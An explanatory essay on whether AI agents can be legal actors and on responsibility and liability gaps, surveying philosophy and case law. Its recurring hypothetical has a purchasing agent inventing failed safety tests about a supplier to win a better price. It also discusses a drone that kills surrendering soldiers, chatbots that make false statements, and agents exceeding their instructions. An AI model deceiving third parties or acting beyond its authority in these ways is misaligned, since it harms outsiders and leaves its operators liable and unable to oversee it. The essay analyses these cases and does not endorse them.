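# AI Agents as Legal Actors: Systems Theory, Corporate Personhood and the Responsibility Gap

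## What it means to treat an AI agent as a legal actor

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking steps without a person approving each one. An agent asked to arrange a holiday may choose the destination, compare hotels, negotiate a room rate with the hotel's own AI agent, and pay. When an agent causes harm, a court has to find a person or company to hold liable, because no AI system has yet become a legal person (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Sometimes there may be nobody to hold liable, because everyone involved took proper care and the harm happened anyway. One proposal is to give AI agents their own legal status, suited to what they do, much as legislatures once did for companies. Lawyers, sociologists and philosophers disagree about this proposal, and much of the disagreement is about whether such a status would make it easier or harder to hold anyone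 to account.

### Cause, actor, person and liable party

"The AI did it" can mean that the AI system was a cause of the harm, that it performed the harmful act, that it is a legal person, or that it is liable. If a van driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the van is a cause of the injury, but the driver is the actor. The driver and the delivery company are both legal persons, and the company is liable for the driver's carelessness even if nobody in its offices did anything wrong.

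English courts first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the thing in question, and by that test software can cause harm as easily as ice or a loose roof tile. A claim against a person also requires that the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of what that person did, and that no unconnected event broke the chain between the two. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that AI systems make both the first test and these further requirements harder to apply. If nobody can tell why a system produced an output, it is hard to prove that better conduct by the developer would have prevented it. A defendant may also argue that the surprising output was the event that broke the chain.

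To treat something as an actor is to attribute acts to it, and the physical facts alone do not settle whether an event is the act of a particular person or thing. Some theorists decide by asking what the attribution would achieve, whether or not the entity has a mind, an approach called functional attribution. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) sets two conditions for what it calls a legal actor: the law must attribute actions to the entity itself, and it must impose duties on that entity. The article considers the objection that an AI system is only a tool, and that after a stabbing we blame the stabber and not the knife. It replies that if a knife could perceive the coming murder and pull in its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good reason to want the duty, but it leaves open whether a failure to meet it would be the knife's wrong or its maker's.

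At present AI agents have no such duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. People can still say that an AI agent "broke the law" as shorthand for conduct that would have been unlawful if a human had done it. O'Keefe thinks this shorthand is too weak for two reasons. First, AI agents may soon do things that no human could do, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would have no human conduct to compare these with. Second, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an entity without duties cannot commit one.

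A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons. All others are juristic persons, chiefly companies but also states, religious bodies and international organisations. Chesterman (2026) observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most of these consist of people acting together, though India has given legal personality to temples and New Zealand to a river. Chesterman has little doubt that a state could give AI systems legal personality too, but argues that for now none should, and regards Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement of "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia as a publicity stunt. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), AI systems are objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled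 on the matter.

Legal status can be partial. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, owing obligations and going to court in one's own name. Different kinds of person hold different bundles. A company can own a factory but cannot marry, and a child has rights but owes fewer duties than an adult. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person but not much of an actor, since it has human guardians to protect it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each AI system only the parts of the bundle that solve a practical problem. A system might make contracts and face sanctions, for instance, without a right to vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. Legal status for some purposes only, such as making contracts for someone else, is called partial legal capacity.

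Duties without any rights are much rarer than rights without duties. The historical case is slavery, which O'Keefe et al. mention for completeness and reject as a model. They also wonder whether a society could keep withholding rights from AI agents once the agents had become economically important. They propose giving AI agents only duties, and say this does not make the agents legal persons because they reserve that term for holders of both rights and duties. Under the wider definition, which requires only one or the other, their legal actor would be a legal person of a very limited kind. Part of the dispute over AI personhood is therefore about how to define the term, and it is more useful to ask which rights and duties each proposal contains.

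Liability, finally, is the obligation to remedy a harm, usually with money. It can fall on someone who did not do the harmful act. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for a wrong committed by another who acts for it, as the delivery company is for its driver. Sometimes nobody is liable. Much of the harm people do to one another leads to no claim, and the Law Commission points out that harm without a liable party is not unique to AI.

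### What accountability has to do

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. This description does not include the victim, who brings the case in tort law, the part of private law that deals with civil wrongs. A tort suit lets the victim "seek a remedy from the person who injured her" (*Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

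Across these accounts, accountability serves four purposes. It compensates victims. It deters harm by giving those who could prevent it a reason to do so. It requires someone to explain what happened, which victims may want for its own sake and others need in order to prevent it from happening again. It also assigns blame, so that the wrong is publicly attributed to someone.

An arrangement can do one of these jobs well and another badly. An insurance fund may pay every victim without anyone finding out what went wrong, and a public inquiry may establish the cause without compensating anyone. Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault, gets the victim paid but leaves blame undecided. Theorists also disagree about which job matters most. Economic analysis, historically the dominant theory of tort, focuses mainly on incentives, while its main rivals focus on justice,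 rights and duties. Someone who cares about deterrence and someone who cares about blame can therefore agree on what a legal status for AI agents would do and still disagree on whether to adopt it.

### The supplier case

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy components and gives it the goal of getting a better price from one supplier. A supplier that loses customers may have to lower its prices. The agent writes to other buyers, falsely claiming that this supplier's parts fail safety tests, and the supplier loses €2 million in orders. The developer, which built and trained the agent, had tested it with due care, and the manufacturer, as the operator, had monitored it with due care. Nobody told the agent to lie or knew that it had.

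*Law at the Speed of AI* lists questions that the law must be able to answer about every act of an AI agent, including for whom it acts, with what authority, and who is liable. This agent clearly acted for the manufacturer. Its authority is less clear, since the manufacturer set it to bargain over a price, not to write to strangers about safety. Liability is harder still, and English law is a convenient test case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026, deals with harms of this kind, which no person inflicted deliberately. It does not bind the courts, though judges are likely to consult it.

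The AI agent is the easiest candidate to rule out. It has no legal personality, so the supplier cannot sue it.

The operator is the most likely to pay damages, but it can avoid liability in several ways. A claim in negligence requires a duty of care and a breach of it. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The injury may well be foreseeable, since any robot moving around a home could hurt a child, but a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has breached no duty and is not liable. The manufacturer can make the same defence. Vicarious liability does not apply either. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the final statement, explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Some duties,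 however, cannot be passed on to anyone else, such as an employer's duty to its workers or a hospital's to its patients. A party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done through AI even if it was not careless. A buyer's relationship with a supplier looks quite different from these.

If a human buyer employed by the manufacturer had told the same lie in the course of the job, the supplier could have sued the manufacturer for it, however carefully the manufacturer had supervised the buyer. The supplier loses that claim when software replaces the employee. In *Tort Law and AI*, Lim and Morgan (2024) expect liability gaps to open in this way as AI systems take over employees' work, leaving harms that seem to call for compensation but that no one is legally required to pay for. They argue that new technology should not erode victims' rights.

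The false statement gives the supplier a stronger basis for a claim. A company may be liable for an AI system's misstatement if the system makes it on the company's behalf or the company adopts it, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. For defamation, the taskforce suggests asking whether the company "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Participation or authorisation is more likely if someone at the company reviews the output first, or if the company deploys the AI system to publish statements to the public. A purchasing agent that sends its own messages to other firms fits neither description well. An operator that reads every message before it goes out is therefore more exposed to a defamation claim than one that does not, though it would also have a better chance of catching the lie. Where a claim or a criminal charge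 depends on knowledge or recklessness, the manufacturer's ignorance helps its defence. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system learns that false statements win over investors. No employee sees the messages, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the company knew of them or recklessly ran the risk.

The developer is further removed from the harm and also took due care. It may argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a lie about safety tests, although the Law Commission notes that even a very small risk can count as foreseeable in negligence. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger", but a carefully tested purchasing system is not an obvious example. Strict liability for defective products does not help the supplier, because it covers physical harm and the supplier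 has lost only orders.

That leaves the employees who set the agent's goal and supervised it, and the firms further up the supply chain that prepared training data, adapted the model or wrote the surrounding software. The employees were not careless. The Law Commission says it is currently unclear what duties the other firms owe to a stranger at the end of the chain.

The supplier may therefore lose, although the taskforce believes that existing English law can deal with most harms from AI. If the supplier does lose, accountability serves none of its four purposes. The supplier bears the €2 million loss itself. The developer and the operator have already taken the care that negligence law requires, and have little legal reason to take more. They also hold the records that might explain the lie, which may be protected as trade secrets, and the AI agent's own account of its reasons may be unreliable.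 Finally, there is no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone seems to be responsible but no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

### Four legal positions for an AI agent

The law could place the manufacturer's AI agent in any of four positions, here in order of increasing independence.

An AI agent could be treated as a tool, which is roughly the law's current position. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI systems as property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. Statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States recognise contracts concluded by software, but they do not make the software a person. On this view, the false message occurred while the manufacturer was using its equipment, and the supplier's claim depends on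 what the manufacturer did, knew or authorised.

An AI agent could be an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts for another, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents of this kind under the common law, and mentions a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. Chesterman describes a version that would grant the system partial legal capacity for limited uses such as trading or logistics. The system could act on behalf of humans but never in its own name, and the humans would remain liable. The supplier would then argue that the agent spoke for the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would reply that the agent had no authority to say such things. To make the manufacturer liable as an employer is, the supplier would also need a rule under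 which the lie counts as the agent's wrong.

The AI agent could be a member of a human-machine association. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist who builds on Niklas Luhmann's sociology, calls a close association of people and algorithms a hybrid when its decisions cannot be traced to one member. In the supplier case, the actor would be the whole purchasing operation, including staff and software. The supplier would not have to show which of them produced the lie, but the law would need a rule for dividing the €2 million among the people and companies behind the operation.

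Alternatively, the AI agent could own assets and owe duties itself, as a juristic person, and the supplier would sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues compare this with maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a judgment when its owners are far away or hard to identify. They suggest that a court might similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital. The Law Commission lists filling liability gaps as one reason to grant AI systems this status, and the danger that developers would use the AI system as a shield as one reason not to. It also foresees difficulty in arranging for an AI system to hold funds. If the purchasing agent held €50,000, the supplier could win its case and still be short by €1.95 million.

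## The responsibility gap

Everyone in the supplier case took proper care, yet it is hard to accept that nobody was responsible for the lie. Matthias named this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its examples are lifts, toy robots and Mars rovers, but the argument applies to AI agents with little change.

### Matthias's argument

We can fairly hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, which for Matthias means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between courses of action. With ordinary machines, we can use this condition to decide who is responsible. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible,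 because nobody expects candles to explode.

Matthias argues that nobody has this control over learning machines. The programmer of conventional software writes every line and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a set of rules, so the programmer can only test it and watch the results. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the learning may continue after the machine has gone into service. Its maker then has to allow mistakes, because the machine learns by making them. Software agents also act where their maker can't see them, so the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in.

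The operator does not gain the control that the programmer loses, because nobody can usefully supervise a machine that has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias imagines a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and a great deal of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible, but that proof does not predict this particular wait.

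Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either the maker or the operator responsible. Society could avoid the problem by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because simpler machines cannot do the same work. If society keeps using them, it faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. He therefore needs to explain why the lift is a responsibility gap and the rover only an accident. His answer seems to be that the lift's behaviour belongs to the lift itself, because its software selected which floor to serve, whereas nothing selected the sandstorm. If so, the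 gap depends on treating what the machine does as something like an act.

### Sparrow's war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts with a clear case of such an act, in which an AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system knows the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. There is no targeting error or confusion in the orders. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

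If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including those in use in 2007. But a more autonomous weapon would choose its own targets. The officer's orders would influence that choice without determining it, so punishing the officer would mean punishing them for a decision they did not make.

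Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if we had punished the wrong robot. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would still put a moral person at risk.

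Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Autonomous weapons would likewise fall between tools and moral agents. Sparrow also believes that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, because killing people without this treats them like vermin. He therefore concludes that using such weapons at all would be wrong.

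Much of this rests on Sparrow's claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That claim is too strong for human agents, since someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even if the killer acted freely. If the officer in Sparrow's case is not responsible, it is because the officer did not intend the killing and could not foresee it. Autonomy matters because it makes an agent's actions harder to foresee, as in Matthias's argument.

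### Different kinds of gap

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and so also blame and compensation. Later writers have separated them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, which can occur independently.

A culpability gap, the kind Matthias and Sparrow describe, opens when nobody deserves blame because everyone has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, the software companies and the agencies that license drivers and regulate traffic all played a part in the crash, and each may truthfully say they could not have predicted it. The problem predates learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms that no individual could have prevented, which political theorists call the problem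 of many hands.

In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. For instance, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. A public accountability gap is the same failure in government. Some American states allocated welfare benefits using software from private contractors, who could not or would not explain its mistakes.

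An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use an AI system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that a new product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not the manager's concern. This gap makes harm harder to prevent, while a culpability gap leaves nobody to blame and the two accountability gaps leave the victim without an explanation.

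Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds a gap rooted in human psychology. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots cause more harm, people will often find no culprit, because the robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it. Even if some blame remains, it may be spread thinly over a large team. The retribution gap is the difference between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, so unlike a culpability gap, it exists only when people are angry about the harm.

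Danaher doubts that punishing an organisation would satisfy this desire. After the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public was not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

All of these differ from a liability gap, which concerns only payment and which Danaher thinks is much easier to close. A legislature can introduce strict liability, extend vicarious liability or set up an insurance fund, and the victim will receive money even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. These measures don't make anyone blameworthy, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that they could even distract from the other gaps. A rich company can pay damages without changing its conduct, and liability law does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody. People can also deserve blame when they have no legal duty to pay. Suing individuals for their tiny shares of pollution would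 make little sense, but we can still criticise them for polluting.

### Knowing that something may go wrong

Matthias's argument requires foresight, but a company may foresee that its machine will make mistakes without being able to predict any particular one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training who decides to use an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it kills civilians, as can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. However, he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

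Danaher replies that we do not usually call people reckless for making a useful device that others may misuse. If a robot's designers could not reasonably have expected its behaviour, they would not deserve heavy blame.

Both sides have a point, because knowingly taking a risk is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. A commander who uses an erratic weapon near civilians has taken an unreasonable risk. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors probably has not. If the system then misdiagnoses a patient, there may be nobody to blame. Holding people responsible for the risks they knowingly took therefore closes many supposed gaps, but not those where the risk was reasonable.

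Some philosophers accept these remaining gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller think we can accept the same from AI as long as its makers keep the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI, which is the point in dispute. They also worry about leaving the standard to engineers, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect. Courts faced a similar problem in deciding whether doctors were negligent, and have tended to stop relying only on professional opinion.

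### Sharing responsibility and accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers the programmers, the officer and the machine separately and rejects each as the bearer of responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be shared along the military chain of command, so there is no need to find one person who bears all of it.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer. Kiener calls this obligation strict moral answerability. It arises when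 people cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything the duty required.

Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. An engineer designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both people contributed to it and have to answer for it. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it, so the engineer cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the owner must answer too.

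This is a good account of what blameless people owe to those they harm, but it is less than Matthias and Sparrow were looking for. Someone answerable in Kiener's sense can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, so the culpability gap remains. The explanation they owe may also be thin. Kiener allows that it can sometimes be enough to say that they did their best and the failure was beyond their control, but a victim would learn little from that about why the machine did what it did. Kiener's view is also controversial. Most philosophers who write about answerability think that people answer only for things that reflect their judgement, and one of them, Shoemaker, expressly excludes the lorry driver.

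Someone might also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever the machines do. Danaher considers a similar rule under which the senior managers of a company that releases robots would be responsible for them as commanders are for troops. Managers who knew this beforehand would have a reason to hold back dangerous products or fit them with an off switch.

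If the officer accepts responsibility in advance, this largely answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since a volunteer has less to complain about. It is harder to see how signing a document could make someone deserve blame for a later atrocity. If I guarantee a friend's loan and the friend dishonestly refuses to repay it, I owe the money, but I have not been dishonest. Likewise, a volunteer can take on the duties to pay, explain and resign, but not guilt for the atrocity.

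### Denying the gap and welcoming it

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates responsibility gaps, and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to human beings, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, the demand for someone to blame is a mistake and there is still no gap. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

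The dilemma works against anyone who thinks that a guilty person is escaping. Danaher had already accepted that in a retribution gap, by definition, nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But a mistaken demand for punishment can still do damage, because people who want a culprit may settle on whoever is nearest, such as the user of an automated driving system who had no say in its design. People who can regularly avoid blame also have less reason to prevent harm, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out. Tigard's argument does not remove either problem, whether or not we call them gaps.

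Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), relate the dispute to an older one about how much reactive attitudes should count in a theory of responsibility. Reactive attitudes are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, towards people for what they do. If resentment is a guide to who is responsible, resentment with no fitting target is a puzzle. Philosophers who give such feelings little weight will find it easier to agree with Tigard.

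In a 2022 article, Danaher argues instead that gaps exist and that some are welcome. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves some wrong behind. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People can pretend that such a choice is not tragic, make it and live with the distress, or pass the choice and the distress to someone else. Present-day machines do not suffer this distress, so delegating the choice to a machine can reduce the total burden, but only if we accept that nobody will bear the responsibility that a human decision-maker would have borne. Danaher limits the argument to reliable systems and choices that really are tragic, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

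The philosopher Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce responsibility for it. On this view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it oneself would not be, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. Danaher also thinks that people should not be blamed for tragic choices. If that is right, though, the managers would not have deserved blame for dividing the budget themselves, so using the machine spares them distress but not deserved blame.

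Companies could also use this argument to evade responsibility. Danaher discusses Rubel and colleagues' example of Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when it denied responsibility for facilitating antisemitic advertisements. Danaher's remedy is to ask openly, before delegating a choice, whether it is really tragic. The remedy also includes social insurance funds for people who suffer serious unexpected harm, so even this defence of responsibility gaps allows victims to be compensated.

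### AI agents and the supplier case

Work on today's AI agents suggests the gap could widen in ways Matthias did not discuss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes current AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever, and reports that some scholars think a responsibility gap has already arrived. It defines the gap as a mismatch between how we attribute responsibility and how we think we should. By this definition, poorly suited laws could create a gap even if people had plenty of control over the system. The law normally traces harm done by an object back to a person or treats it as an act of God, but an AI agent that seems to act on purpose does not fit easily into either category.

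Leibo and colleagues are interested in long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour. Such agents fit Matthias's description of machines whose surroundings continue to shape them after release. Leibo and colleagues also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then does harm, there is no operator whose foresight or carelessness we could examine. Its code may come from open-source contributors around the world, which makes it hard to trace the harm to a developer. This gap would be wider than Matthias's, because strict liability and blank-check responsibility both need a person or company to bear them.

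That agent is hypothetical. Where an agent has a known operator, greater autonomy makes each particular act harder to foresee, but it also weakens the operator's claim to have been unaware of the risk, as people learn that agents sometimes behave badly.

The manufacturer in the supplier case is an operator of this kind. By Matthias's argument, neither the manufacturer nor the developer would be responsible, since neither could foresee the lie. But if the manufacturer's managers knew that AI purchasing agents sometimes deceive people to reach a goal, they knowingly took a risk by letting one write to strangers without review. They are to blame unless a better price was worth that risk. The example assumes that they took due care, so suppose the risk was worth taking. Then the culpability gap is real, because nobody is culpable.

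On Kiener's view, each company still owes the supplier an answer if it contributed to the lie and had a duty to guard against such false statements. The companies can describe their testing and monitoring but may be unable to explain why the agent lied, so a moral accountability gap may remain. An active responsibility gap may also have existed before the lie, if nobody at either company thought it their job to ask what the agent might tell outsiders. Danaher's defence of welcome gaps does not help the companies, because no conflict of obligations required anyone to lie about safety tests.

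The supplier is still likely to want someone to blame, because the message looks malicious. The employee who gave the agent its goal is an obvious scapegoat.

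## How existing law holds people and companies liable

The supplier has little reason to blame the employee who gave the purchasing agent its goal, but may have more reason to blame the companies behind the agent. Many lawyers think courts can hold such companies liable without treating the AI agent as an actor. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of conduct, which "can operate without status" (quoted by the law firm Jones Walker). A court could find that an AI system's conduct counts as intentional under a particular rule, attribute it to the developer or operator, and order that company to pay. They think this achieves the practical results that supporters of AI personhood want. Whether it does depends on what a victim has to prove against the company, which varies considerably between kinds of claim.

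### The output as the operator's own act

The simplest approach is to ignore the agent's autonomy. American contract law did this in 1999 with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract with each other even if no human knew of the deal or looked at its terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual. The official commentary describes such a program as a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, but left it to the courts to adjust when such programs arrived.

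Under Section 14, a court can find that a contract exists, but tort law governs cases where an agent lies to strangers.

The best-known tort case is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won about C$800, including interest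 and fees.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and it succeeded because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had taken such care might have had a defence, so the case does not make companies answerable for whatever their AI systems say, though people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

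In September 2025, a Hamburg court went further and treated a post by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as xAI's own statement. Grok had falsely claimed on its own social media account that the campaign group Campact received public money. On the court's reasoning, it does not matter whether anyone at xAI wrote or read the post. The order was an interim injunction, so it barred xAI from repeating the claim but did not compensate Campact.

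American courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI agents that act as well as speak. In *Amazon v Perplexity* (March 2026), a federal judge in California provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping agent into customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this but Amazon had not, and the judge treated the agent's access as Perplexity's. An appeals court then suspended the order. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), another judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to argue that the company Workday, rather than its application-screening software, was the employers' agent under discrimination law.

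### Negligence

Most claimants will have to show that someone was careless. Under California's general rule, as set out in the Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025), people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

A company may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent would do. This defence is often weaker than it sounds because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion nobody could have expected. The workers' employer was still liable, since burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions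 are now so common that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This removes much of the legal force of Matthias's argument, which concerned particular acts. To decide whether the company was careless, a court still has to weigh the risk against the burden of the precautions that would have reduced it.

California law also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026). The defendant may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company can therefore argue that it took care and could not have known the harm would occur, and this argument produces liability gaps.

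That argument helped OpenAI win *Walters v OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, given its efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. Walters also lost for other reasons, including that the journalist had not believed the claim.

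Negligence law also protects people's bodies and property much better than their income. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a factory. The owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on batches it could not process while the power was off. Lawyers call this second loss pure economic loss, and English courts generally refuse to compensate it in negligence unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. AI agents that trade, negotiate and send messages will mostly cause losses of this kind.

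Finally, a claimant has to prove what happened inside the AI system. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Businesses and individuals could have used these rules. The directive would not have helped against a careful company, because the claimant would first have had to prove fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so European claimants still depend on each country's rules of proof.

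### Defective products

Product liability concerns the product a company sold rather than the company's conduct. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its authors supply non-commercially.

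The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This addresses Matthias's problem directly, at least for compensation. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software through updates also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale.

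The directive gives claimants some of the help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have given. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. A developer would struggle to use this defence for faults that researchers have already documented in AI agents, such as deception.

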